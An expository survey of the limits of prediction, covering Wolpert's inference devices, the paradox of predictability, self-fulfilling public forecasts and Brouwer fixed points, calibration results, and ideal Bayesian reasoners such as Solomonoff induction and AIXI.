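The bound requires both setups to be equally likely. Wolpert's general formula covers other probabilities. If each device independently has one of its setups only 1 percent of the time, both accuracies can be 0.99. Wolpert compares the bound to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which also limits a product of two uncertainties. But the theory of inference devices doesn't involve distances or times, and unlike Heisenberg's limit, this one nearly disappears when conflicting setups are rare.

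### Whether the unanswerable question matters

The definition of weak inference covers the question "Is your conclusion no?", even though it may look like a trick, because a device that infers a yes-or-no fact has to be able to answer both the question and its negation. Wolpert defends this requirement by arguing that a scientist who had really observed something could answer any such question about the result. The requirement is easy to meet for facts about the outside world. A device that can tell whether a lamp is on only has to reverse its answer to tell whether the lamp is off. This doesn't work when the question is about the device's own answer, because reversing the answer also changes which answer is correct.

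Suppose a device no longer had to answer the negation of a question correctly as well. Every device would then count as inferring its own conclusion, but only because any answer to "Is your conclusion yes?" is correct, even one from a broken display. Every device would still fail on some yes-or-no fact. Let $\Gamma$ be "yes" in exactly those histories where the device concludes "no". The device then always answers "Is $\Gamma$ yes?" incorrectly.

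A better objection is that hardly anyone needs the answer to such a question. Wolpert accepts that the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want a device to infer some particular set of facts, not every possible one. As long as there are at least three possible histories, for any single function $\Gamma$, there is a device that infers it. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which is that no device can answer every question. Similarly, D's existence doesn't stop another program from predicting D.

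The positive result is weaker than it sounds, however, because the device in Wolpert's proof does not predict anything in the ordinary sense. Suppose there are three possible histories, each with its own setup. The lamp is off in the first and on in the other two. The device concludes "yes" in the second history and "no" in the first and third. The first setup gives a correct answer to "Is the lamp on?", because the lamp is off and the device concludes "no". The third setup gives a correct answer to "Is the lamp off?", because the lamp is on and the device again concludes "no". Both answers are correct only because whoever chose the setup also chose the state of the lamp.

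Wolpert acknowledges that the definition is undemanding. A device can meet it by being right by accident, and need not know which question it is answering. This makes the impossibility results stronger, because a device that fails this definition would also fail any stricter one. It also means that showing a useful predictor exists requires looking at how the device gets its answers.

The two-device theorem is harder to dismiss as a trick, because it concerns an ordinary kind of question. A chess player, for example, may try to work out what an opponent has concluded while the opponent tries to do the same. Philosophers have long argued about people who hear a prediction and defy it, and there too the prediction is one of the causes of what the person does.

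A device can predict its own actions without any such conflict. In the table of four histories, we can replace the lamp with a number, 7 or 8, that the device will print at noon. The setup fixes both the number and the question, which is either "Will you print 7?" or "Will you print 8?" The device's conclusion can be correct in all four histories, so it weakly infers what it will do. The proof rules out inferring the "yes" or "no" that the device gives as its answer, but it doesn't rule out inferring the number printed afterwards, provided that the printing doesn't depend on the answer in a way that makes the answer false.

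## Predicting a system that is told the prediction and defies it

In a deterministic world, anyone who knew all the laws and the complete state at one moment could in principle predict everything that happens later. Yet an electrician could build a box that is told which digit it will display, 0 or 1, and then displays the other. A perfect predictor that has to give the box its prediction seems certain to be right, because it never makes mistakes, but also certain to be wrong, because the box will display the other digit. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*. It concerns a later event in a separate machine, whereas Wolpert's unanswerable question concerns the predictor's own answer.

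### Three premises and no solution

Rummens and Cuypers reduce the paradox to three premises. Suppose the predictor has to write a digit $P$ on a slip of paper at 11:59, and the box displays a digit $A$ at noon.

1. The prediction is correct: $P = A$.
2. The box receives the slip before noon. This is the *revelation condition*.
3. If the box receives the slip, it displays the other digit: $A = 1 - P$.

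Together they require that $P = 1 - P$, which is false for both 0 and 1.

The box will still display something at noon. Suppose the predictor writes 0 by default whenever it can't find a correct answer. Then the box receives a 0 and displays a 1. The laws and the starting state determine both digits, and anyone who knows about the default can work them out in advance. Even the predictor can know that the box will display 1, but it can't write 1 on the slip without making the box display 0. The paradox therefore shows only that a predictor inside a deterministic world can't always deliver a correct prediction, and it doesn't refute determinism.

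Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference between inside and outside by counting equations. If $U_0$ is the state of the universe at 11 o'clock, the laws determine both digits:

$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0).$$

An observer outside the universe makes a separate prediction $P^*$ and has to satisfy $P^* = A$, which is always possible because $P^*$ appears in no other equation. The embedded predictor has to satisfy $P = A$, which adds a third equation for the same two digits. The laws already determine whether those digits match. When the display depends on the slip, so that $A = f(P)$, a correct prediction has to be a fixed point of $f$, like the accurate map of the unfinished road. This box has no fixed point, although other systems that receive a forecast do.

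### The debate from Popper to Landsberg and Evans

Karl Popper gave three arguments in 1950. Two concerned a predictor's limited capacity to describe itself, and the third used Gödel's proof that a consistent system containing arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper argued that a computer therefore can't predict at 11 o'clock whether it will be able to settle at noon if the information it holds at that time is consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a designer could make the computer answer every mathematical question with an error message, which would make its behavior at noon easy to predict.

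Popper took the limits on self-prediction to suggest that the universe as a whole is indeterministic, even under classical physics. Takács points out in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that this is a much stronger conclusion than most later authors drew. The predictor that writes 0 by default shows why Popper's conclusion doesn't follow, since its prediction fails in a world where the laws determine every event.

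From 1960 the neuroscientist Donald MacKay applied the idea to people. Suppose Peter's brain is as mechanical as clockwork, and scientists have calculated what he will choose. If they tell him their prediction, hearing it changes his brain, but they made the calculation for a brain that had not heard it. MacKay held that such a prediction is true only if it would stay true whether or not Peter learned of it and believed it. No prediction of a free choice passes this test, so Peter would not be wrong to reject the scientists' prediction. MacKay concluded that the choice is "logically indeterminate" until Peter makes it, and he hoped this would leave room for free will in a mechanical world.

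D. A. Evans and P. T. Landsberg objected in 1972 that this definition of truth assumes what MacKay wanted to prove. It also has odd results. "The kitchen will be dark at eight" is true if nobody turns on the light, even if hearing the sentence would have made somebody turn it on. Rummens and Cuypers add that unpredictability is neither sufficient nor necessary for freedom. The box defies predictions without being free, and a person who helps a neighbour mend a shed, as someone predicted, may do so freely.

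In 1965, Michael Scriven described a version in which nobody tells the subject the prediction. The subject has the same information and ability to calculate as the predictor, works out the prediction alone, and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction. Rummens and Cuypers reply that he confused what the information implies with what someone inside the world can derive from it. In their view, the information does imply the subject's choice, but the predictor can't derive that choice without changing it.

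David Lewis and Jane Richardson answered Scriven in 1966 by looking at how fast the two sides calculate. The predictor can work out how the subject will react to a first prediction and revise it, the subject can work out the revision and react to that, and so on. Whoever is ahead when time runs out wins. Rummens and Cuypers consider three versions of this race:

- If both sides calculate at finite speeds, every predictor loses to some faster subject, so no predictor succeeds against all of them.
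- If both are infinitely fast, the answer flips between 0 and 1 without end.
- If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it wins, but only by waiting until the last moment.

The fixed deadline that they require, here 11:59, rules out all three versions.

In 1970 Landsberg and Evans described the problem as an equation in which the prediction appears on both sides, and noted that a programmer could easily make a computer defy predictions. Because they were answering MacKay, they put their argument in terms of a person's brain state, which Rummens and Cuypers find cumbersome. Syrakos (2023), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, considers their analysis the clearest so far.

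### A prediction in a sealed envelope

Suppose the predictor seals the slip in an envelope that nobody opens until after noon, and the box displays 0 when it receives no prediction. The predictor can now write 0 and be right. In a similar example from Takács, a person predicts a neighbour's vote and posts the prediction, which the neighbour reads only after voting.

The envelope gives the predictor no extra information or computing power. It only stops the slip from affecting the display. This supports Rummens and Cuypers's diagnosis, which rejects the premise that a prediction merely describes the world. An embedded prediction is also an event whose effects sometimes make it false. Usually the effects are too small to matter. For example, a computer that calculates Jupiter's orbit exerts a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but astronomers can ignore that pull.

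*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) disputes a different premise, that a part of a deterministic world can know the world's complete state at some earlier time. In Newton's physics, a list of objects and forces implies what happens next only if it is complete. An unlisted object could change the outcome, and nobody inside the world can establish that there are none. In special relativity, the speed of light limits what can be known, as it did for Mary and Sirius. At 11:59, light that will reach the box by noon can still be on its way.

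These limits apply to the sealed prediction too, yet that prediction can be right. Missing information therefore explains why no embedded predictor can be absolutely certain about the display, but not why delivering the slip makes every prediction wrong. Ismael addresses this with a second point about interference, which is close to Rummens and Cuypers's. When the past can affect the display only through the prediction, facts about the past can't help the predictor deliver a correct one.

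Dorst raises another objection in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. A predictor that can't know its list is complete could still correctly guess that it is. Dorst also imagines a world like the Game of Life, but with clearly marked edges. An agent there could visit every part of the grid and use the laws to work out the complete state at some past moment. The box would defeat these predictors too.

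Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that the paradox gives no reason to rule out a perfect predictor inside the world. In their example, a speaker claims to predict correctly that you will have eggs for breakfast, then adds that you will choose not to because you heard the prediction. The two claims contradict each other whether or not the world is deterministic and however much the speaker knows. Similarly, a perfect predictor and a box that defies every prediction it is told can each be possible, even though the predictor can't give the box a correct prediction.

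### An outsider who has to speak

Syrakos describes a small world consisting of a row of dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. In one slot, the block props up the last domino, and in the other it leaves the domino free to fall. Someone outside this world knows its laws and its state completely, and has to predict whether the last domino will fall. The outsider has to announce "fall" by propping up the domino with the block, and "stand" by putting the block in the other slot, so either prediction turns out wrong.

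The same thing happens in algebra. The equation $x - 1 = 0$ has the solution $x = 1$. But suppose that reporting an answer $p$ adds $p$ to the right-hand side, so the equation becomes $x - 1 = p$. The answer is then correct only if $p = 1 + p$, which no number satisfies.

Syrakos denies that the outsider's task is to make a prediction. Without the meanings attached to the slots, the outsider is told either to prop up the last domino and have it fall or to leave it unsupported and have it stand, and the laws exclude both. This analysis is compatible with Rummens and Cuypers's, although the term "external" means different things in the two. Syrakos calls any predictor outside the system external, but Rummens and Cuypers also require that the predictor not affect the system, so by their definition the outsider stops being external when it moves the block. However, the case counts against Ismael's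 first point, because the outsider has all the information and still fails.

Victor Gijsbers thinks that even an outsider that keeps its prediction secret may fail. In Takács's account, Gijsbers denies that having no effect on the world is enough to let an outsider predict everything. The outsider also needs a procedure for deriving a prediction from the starting state. If a device inside the world can carry out the same procedure, it can compute the prediction and do the opposite without being told it. Gijsbers therefore thinks the paradox requires neither that the predictor be inside the world nor that it reveal its prediction, and he traces the paradox to the halting problem.

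The argument has a gap when the predicted event has a fixed time. Suppose a computer outside the room with the robot and the lamp simulates the room tick by tick. If it follows the law exactly, it always predicts the lamp's state at noon correctly. If a robot in the room finished the same simulation before noon, it could do the opposite and make the computer wrong, so no robot in the room can finish in time. The computer can finish because it doesn't depend on the room's clock or memory. External and embedded predictors therefore still differ. Gijsbers is right about questions with no time limit, since even an outsider has no procedure that solves the halting problem in every case. Syrakos likewise objects that the halting problem concerns unlimited time, while the paradox concerns an event at a known moment.

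Rummens replied to Gijsbers in 2024. According to Takács, Rummens called the link to the halting problem an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents, and insisted that a prediction is a physical event, such as a record in memory or a brain state. The first claim goes too far, because an ordinary computer can run D, the program that defies its predictor.

### A box that reads the predictor's memory

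Suppose the box reads the predictor's memory at 11:59 instead of waiting for a slip. Sealing the prediction in an envelope then doesn't hide it from the box, because the predictor reveals the prediction as soon as it records it in a form the box can decode. Scriven's subject also learns the prediction without being told, by calculating it.

This case also limits the claim that the predictor can know what the display will show. The predictor that wrote 0 by default could correctly believe that the display would show 1, because the box responded only to the slip. If the box instead finds the predictor's real belief about the display and shows the opposite, the predictor cannot hold a correct belief about the display at 11:59. A bystander whose memory the box doesn't read can still be right. The laws still determine the display, and the bystander needs no information that the predictor lacks.

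Takács considers self-prediction the basic form of the paradox. Once the box's behaviour depends on the predictor's, the two form a single system, so the predictor would have to predict itself. Takács rejects the premise that a physical system can calculate its own future decisions, and adapts an example from MacKay to show why. A computer calculates Peter's decision from a complete description of his brain, and Peter reads the result on a monitor. Reading it changes his brain, so a correct prediction has to take the reading into account. But Peter then reads the new prediction, which changes his brain again, and so on.

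The steps go on without end only if each reading changes Peter's decision. A reading can change his brain without changing his decision. If the monitor shows that he will order the dish he has been looking forward to all day, he can read this and still order it. Takács's argument shows only that a prediction may become out of date once its subject knows it.

Syrakos has an argument against self-prediction that doesn't involve defiance. Suppose a computer predicts its own states twice as fast as they occur. After 5 seconds, its memory represents its state at 10 seconds. That state represents its state at 20 seconds, which represents its state at 40, and so on. A finite memory would therefore contain the computer's whole infinite future. This is a good reason to doubt that a computer could keep predicting its complete state using the same code, but it doesn't apply to a computer that predicts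 one digit on its own display.

### Whether the answer depends on what laws are

Ismael gave an earlier answer in the 2016 book *How Physics Makes Us Free*, but has since replaced it with the argument about missing information. Dorst defends the earlier answer, which depends on what laws of nature are, a matter of dispute. On one view, laws exist now and produce or constrain what happens next. On the *Humean* view, named after David Hume, they are only patterns in everything that ever happens. Dorst compares Humean laws to a melody, which someone may recognise after four notes even though the notes still to come help determine which melody it is.

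On the Humean view, the digit on the box's display is one of the facts that the laws summarise. If the predictor starts from the correct past state, calculates correctly from a supposed set of laws, and gives the box the result, the box will do the opposite. The supposed laws don't fit what happened, so they were not the laws. Dorst therefore rejects the premise that a predictor with such a box in its future can know the laws, or even guess them correctly.

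Dorst acknowledges that this answer has a serious drawback. If facts about the future already exist, the complete summary exists too, and nothing would stop a predictor from guessing it. The answer therefore requires a view of time on which the future is not yet real, which fits badly with relativity because relativity has no single present moment for the whole universe.

Dorst thinks the drawback may be worth accepting because pointing out the contradiction leaves something unexplained. Suppose Avi has guessed the laws of the universe and its complete state at some past time. Trey, an envious colleague, plans to calculate what Avi's guess implies a box will display and give the box the result. Avi's guess then seems certain to be wrong, however she changes it. If laws are not summaries, her guess is about things already settled, and it is hard to see how Trey's plan could bear on them.

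But the story assumes that Trey will calculate correctly. If Avi's guess is right, its consequences include what Trey's computer does and which digit it gives the box. The display will show the other digit, so the computer's result can't be what the guess implies. Trey's calculation must leave out its own effect on the box, contain some other mistake, or fail to finish in time. Avi's guess can still be correct, and she has no reason to lose confidence in it. Dorst sets aside the possibility that an embedded predictor can't calculate the consequences of the laws, because it seems to matter only if the laws are not computable, but Trey has this problem even with very simple laws.

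The domino world supports this objection. Its laws fit into a few sentences, and the outsider knows them before moving the block. Neither announcement can be correct, whether those laws govern the dominoes or only summarise how they fall.

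## Forecasts that stay true after they are announced

The box that always displays the digit its predictor didn't announce makes both possible announcements false. Many systems react to forecasts less abruptly. A warning of heavy traffic on a bridge keeps some drivers away but not others, so a forecaster can look for a traffic estimate that will still be right after drivers hear it.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence what they predict, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach changes what people do, and that this necessarily invalidates the forecast. Two papers from 1954 showed that a forecast can change what people do and still come true. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, which can win votes for the leading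 candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about market prices. They distinguished a *private* prediction, which has no effect on events, from a *public* one, which may change them, and asked when a public prediction can still come true.

### A curve that has to cross a diagonal

Suppose the probability of a traffic jam on the bridge tomorrow is 0.9 if nobody publishes a forecast. If a forecaster announces the probability $p$, enough drivers stay away to change the real probability to

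$$R(p) = 0.9 - 0.6p.$$

The private prediction of 0.9 is correct as long as it stays private. Once the forecaster announces it, the probability of a jam drops to 0.36. To stay true, an announcement has to be a fixed point of $R$:

$$p = 0.9 - 0.6p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{0.9}{1.6} = 0.5625.$$

If the forecaster announces 56.25 percent, the drivers' reaction makes the probability exactly 56.25 percent.

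Simon used a drawing to show that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The drawing is a square with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the result equals the announcement. The curve of $R$ starts on the left edge, which is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which is on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

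"Without lifting the pencil" means that $R$ is *continuous*, that is, a small enough change in the forecast changes the result by as little as one likes. The drawing illustrates the simplest case of L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, in which every continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself has a fixed point. To prove this, consider the difference $R(p) - p$. It is at least 0 when $p = 0$ and at most 0 when $p = 1$, and a continuous quantity can't get from one side of 0 to the other without being 0 somewhere.

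Brouwer's full theorem also covers forecasts of several numbers, such as a probability for each dish that Peter might order. *Fixed points and free will*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it to an agent that hears such a forecast and then picks an action at random, with probabilities that depend continuously on what it heard. At least one forecast will always match the probabilities that the agent uses after hearing it. MacKay's scientists could therefore tell a Peter who chose this way the correct probability of each dish, although not which dish he would order.

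### Finding the right number

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know a lot to do so. In their model, the price of a commodity depends on the price its suppliers expect, which depends on the published forecast and how much the suppliers believe it. A forecaster who misjudges their trust has the wrong function $R$ and will calculate the wrong fixed point.

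A forecaster who doesn't know $R$ might find the fixed point by trial and error. Suppose the traffic forecaster announces 0.9 and learns from the record of many similar days that the real probability was 0.36. The forecaster then announces 0.36, which makes the real probability 0.684. Repeating the process gives 0.4896 and then 0.60624. Each announcement is on the opposite side of 0.5625 from the previous one and 0.6 times as far away, so the announcements converge to the correct forecast.

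This works because the drivers react weakly enough. If their reaction were $R(p) = 1 - p$, the announcements would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, even though 0.5 is a fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar condition for machine-learning models whose predictions influence the data used to retrain them. If the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, and the measure of error is well behaved, repeated retraining converges on a single model that is the best available for the data it gives rise to.

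### A device with a sharp threshold

A device in place of the drivers could turn on a light exactly when the forecaster announces a probability $p$ below $\frac{1}{2}$ that the light will come on. If $p$ is below $\frac{1}{2}$, the light comes on and the forecast is too low by $1 - p$, which is more than $\frac{1}{2}$. If $p$ is $\frac{1}{2}$ or more, the light stays off and the forecast is too high by $p$. Every forecast therefore misses by at least $\frac{1}{2}$, so its squared error is at least $\frac{1}{4}$. The best forecast is exactly $\frac{1}{2}$.

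In Simon's square, the curve for this device runs along the top edge, then jumps to the bottom edge at $p = \frac{1}{2}$ and continues along it. The curve doesn't meet the diagonal only because of this jump.

A little noise closes the gap. Suppose the device misreads the announcement by a random amount, spread evenly between $-0.01$ and $+0.01$. It still always turns on the light for announcements below 0.49 and never does for announcements above 0.51. In between, the probability that it reads a number below one half is

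$$R(p) = \frac{0.51 - p}{0.02}.$$

This is a steep line instead of a jump, and it crosses the diagonal at $p = 0.5$. If the forecaster announces 50 percent, the light comes on half the time. (The reflective oracles discussed later also use randomness to get past a jump.)

The noise doesn't reduce the forecast's error. The light is still either on or off, so an announcement of 0.5 has a squared error of one quarter every time. But 0.5 is now the true probability that the light is on, whereas the light was certain to stay off when the device read the same announcement perfectly. The forecaster must also be unable to find out the device's reading error in advance. A forecaster who knew it would again face a sharp threshold, in a slightly different place.

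Whether a real device has such noise depends on how it receives the forecast. A reading from a needle on a dial is always a little uncertain, but a computer can tell the text "0.49" from the text "0.50" without fail. A reader commenting on *Fixed points and free will* makes the more general point that computers represent numbers as strings of digits with gaps between them, so a function that is continuous for strings may have no fixed point.

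People may have thresholds too. Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, criticised the 1954 results from the standpoint of social psychology. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the results have survived several logical and mathematical attacks, but critics like Henshel think continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the theorem hardly ever applies. That seems too strong for large groups. If each driver avoids the bridge when the forecast exceeds a personal threshold, but the thresholds differ widely, total traffic still changes gradually as the forecast changes.

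In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a general model of market exchange under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### A finite number of voters

In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon was wrong to use continuous variables. An electorate is finite, so a candidate's share of the vote can only change in steps, and Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to quantities that change in steps. The cosmologist John Barrow made the same objection in a letter to a newspaper in 1998, adding that it removes the apparent conflict between Simon's theorem and the arguments of Popper and MacKay. Simon replied to Aubert that scientists routinely treat large whole numbers as continuous quantities.

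Both sides have a point. In an imagined electorate of 101 people, 50 will vote yes and 50 will vote no, whatever the forecast. The last person votes yes if the published forecast is 50 yes votes or fewer, and no if it is 51 or more. A forecast of 50 therefore produces 51 yes votes, and a forecast of 51 produces 50. No forecast is exactly right, as Aubert said, but these two are each wrong by only one vote.

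Simon's approximation can be made precise. Let $R(j)$ be the number of yes votes after a forecast of $j$, and suppose that raising the forecast by one vote never lowers the result by more than $s$ votes. Somewhere between a forecast of no votes and a forecast of all of them, there are two neighbouring forecasts, $j$ and $j + 1$, of which the lower is not too high and the higher is not too low. The two errors add up to

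$$\big(R(j) - j\big) + \big(j + 1 - R(j+1)\big) \le s + 1,$$

so the better of the two forecasts is wrong by at most $(s+1)/2$ votes. With one contrarian, $s = 1$ and the limit is a single vote. In an electorate of ten million, even an $s$ of 1,000 would allow a forecast within about 500 votes, or 0.005 percentage points.

But a forecaster may care more about which side wins. Among the 101 voters, "yes" needs 51 votes. Announcing a forecast of either result causes the opposite result, so the forecaster can get the number of votes almost right and still be wrong about the winner every time.

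### Long runs of forecasts

A single day's weather can't refute a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain, but a long record can, for example if it rained on only 400 of 1,000 days with that forecast. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for each announced probability, the proportion of days with that forecast on which it rains approaches that probability in the long run.

In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that Bayesian forecasters whose probabilities are consistent with each other must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. They must do so whatever the weather turns out to be, and they can't correct for a poor record without becoming inconsistent. Dawid saw one possible solution, a set of beliefs that would be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather, but he doubted that one existed.

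Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved in less than a page that there isn't. The proof applies to any deterministic forecasting rule, meaning one that calculates each day's probability from the previous forecasts and the weather so far. Oakes used a function with a jump and no fixed point:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } 0 \le x \le \tfrac{1}{2}, \\ 1 - x & \text{if } \tfrac{1}{2} < x \le 1. \end{cases}$$

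Suppose the weather depends on the forecast, so that each day, if the rule's forecast is $x$, it rains with probability $f(x)$. It rains 80 percent of the time on days with a forecast of 30 percent, and 30 percent of the time on days with a forecast of 70 percent. If the rule keeps repeating a forecast $a$, the proportion of rainy days among the days with that forecast approaches $f(a)$, which is never equal to $a$.

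Dawid's published comment on the proof replaced the random weather with a definite rule, under which it rains if the forecast is below one half and stays dry otherwise. The weather then behaves like the threshold device every day. This defeats even a forecaster who never announces the same number twice. The rule divides the days into a rainy group, with forecasts below one half, and a dry group, with forecasts of one half or more. At least one of these groups grows forever, and in that group the average forecast differs from the proportion of rainy days by at least one half.

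If the forecasting rule is a program, another program can run it and predict this weather perfectly, just as a second predictor could correctly predict what program D does.

### Forecasting with a coin

Oakes's proof doesn't apply to a forecaster who randomises. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. The opponent wins if the forecaster can't randomise, but a forecaster who can has a rule that brings the announced probabilities as close as desired to the observed proportions in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

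The opponent may know the rule and see all the earlier forecasts and weather. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that only today's random draw is hidden from it. If the opponent could see that draw before choosing today's weather, it could react to the actual announcement, as Dawid's weather does, and randomizing would not help the forecaster.

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) lists several proofs. The easiest to explain is Sergiu Hart's, which uses von Neumann's theorem about games. If the opponent had to reveal its method in advance, including the odds behind any random choices, the forecaster could work out the probability of rain each day, round it to the nearest percent and announce it. Over enough days, the record would be calibrated to within about a percentage point. Von Neumann proved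 that in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who may randomise loses nothing by committing to a strategy first. So the forecaster must also have a randomised rule that does equally well on average without knowing the opponent's method.

Against a threshold device that has to act before the forecast is drawn, a forecaster can make a good start by tossing a coin to choose between 49 and 51 percent. The device can't turn on the light only on the 49 percent days, because the forecast hasn't been drawn when it acts. If it turns on the light on half of all days, the light will be on for about half of the days with each forecast, and both forecasts will be within about one point of the truth. If it turns on the light more often, the forecaster will see from the record that both forecasts are too low and can switch to higher ones.

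Gupta and Ramdas prove that the error in this kind of calibration can't, in general, shrink faster than in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ days, so reducing it to a tenth takes at least a hundred times as many days. They also show that a forecaster can reduce the error faster, without randomizing, by announcing a narrow interval and being scored on whichever end turns out closer to the outcome.

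### Why calibration is not accuracy

The forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 49 and 51 percent has a good record but tells nobody anything useful about the light. In a simpler example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates between 100 percent and 0 percent and is right every day. Another says 50 percent every day, and it rains on half of those days. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average squared errors are 0 and 0.25.

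The average squared error is the sum of two parts. The first measures how far each forecast is from the observed frequency on the days it was given, and calibration brings this part to 0. The second measures how much the weather varies among days with the same forecast, and calibration doesn't reduce it. Foster and Vohra's result therefore doesn't contradict the minimum error for the threshold device, which applies to each occasion.

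*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) returns to the 1954 question without assuming that outcomes respond continuously to forecasts. It proves that accurate prediction is always possible and can be done efficiently, where "accurate" means calibrated within many overlapping groups of cases, a stronger requirement than ordinary calibration. It also proves that a predictor can meet this standard and still have the largest expected error of any predictor under consideration.

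### When more than one forecast would come true

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several. Suppose the probability that a bank fails after a forecast of $p$ is

$$R(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3,$$

because depositors who expect a failure withdraw their money, which helps to cause one. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 all come true. A forecast of 0.4 leads to a probability of 0.352 and one of 0.6 leads to 0.648, so a forecaster who starts near one half and corrects each forecast by the last result will drift towards 0 or 1.

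A forecaster will be right whether they announce that the bank is certain to survive or certain to fail. Facts about the bank and its depositors don't determine which forecast to publish, so a forecaster who knows $R$ partly chooses whether the bank survives.

Palacio-Vera compares groups of "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, with groups that include many "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a busy road. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, many different forecasts would come true if announced, even where no private prediction could have been reliable. A forecast can fail if trackers only partly believe it. For example, if a forecaster announces that seven eighths of a group will cooperate, knowing that the group will discount the figure by half, only seven sixteenths will cooperate. The public prediction is then false,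 although the forecaster privately predicted the result correctly. If there are enough hermits and people revise their expectations after each mistake, the group settles on a single outcome, which a forecaster can predict without knowing how far people believe forecasts.

Even when only one forecast would come true, a forecaster may have a reason to publish another. Suppose that

$$R(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p.$$

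The only fixed point is 0.5, and announcing it gives an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster announces 1 instead, the event happens 95 percent of the time, so the forecast is slightly too high but its expected squared error is only 0.05. The fixed point is the worst announcement by this measure, because it leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that under every *strictly proper scoring rule*, the forecast with the best expected score can fail to be a fixed point, a forecast that stays true after it is announced. Under such a rule, a forecaster with no influence on events scores best in expectation by reporting honestly. When the forecast does influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, under fairly mild assumptions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish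 two ways of reducing error. *Learning* means fitting the world as it is, and *steering* means pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. For example, a video platform can learn what its visitors like, or it can show a video so prominently that they click on it.

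## Ideal Bayesian reasoners whose hypotheses include themselves

A forecaster who knows how drivers react to a traffic warning can calculate which forecast will still be true after drivers react to it. A Bayesian reasoner without that knowledge would start with a list of hypotheses about its world and learn from experience which to trust. At least one of those hypotheses would have to describe a world that contains the reasoner, but the best-known ideal reasoners have no such hypothesis.

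### Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff designed a predictor for sequences of bits that considers every computable way of producing them. Each hypothesis $\nu$ is a program that gives odds for the next bit, and $\nu(x)$ is the probability it gives to a whole string $x$. The predictor adds up these probabilities, with more weight on simpler hypotheses:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

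Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $\nu$. The predicted probability that the next bit will be 1 is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$, where $x1$ is $x$ followed by a 1.

If a program of 100 bits describes the world correctly, the sum gives any history at least $2^{-100}$ times the probability that this program gives it. This factor stays the same however long the history gets, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

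Nobody can compute these forecasts exactly, because some programs run forever without giving any odds, and no program can identify all of them. A computer can approach $\xi(x)$ from below by running more programs for longer. But a forecast is a ratio of two such sums, so it can rise or fall as they grow. The forecast is therefore only *computable in the limit*, meaning that a program can print guesses that approach the right value, but nobody can tell how close the latest guess is.

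A world that reacts to these forecasts can therefore be missing from the list. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a sequence that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane built to exploit this gap. Every second bit repeats the bit before it, and the bits in between depend on the predictor's own forecasts. The copying rule is very simple, yet at infinitely many of the copied positions the predictor gives the correct bit a probability well below 1.

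Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an agent that chooses actions using a similar weighted sum. It receives observations and rewards, and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called AIXI a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. But AIXI's hypotheses don't include AIXI itself either, because none of the programs on its list can compute its actions.

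Adding an *oracle* for the halting problem does not close the gap. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, and with this one a program could compute Solomonoff's forecasts. But a world may then contain programs that use the oracle, so the list has to include them, and nothing on this longer list can compute the forecasts of a predictor for it. Kusum notes that the same happens with every oracle whose answers are deterministic.

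### Two reasoners that model each other

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that when the same players repeat a game forever, their play approaches a *Nash equilibrium* if each plays the best reply to beliefs that contain a *grain of truth*. Beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give the other players' true strategies a probability above zero, and in a Nash equilibrium no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

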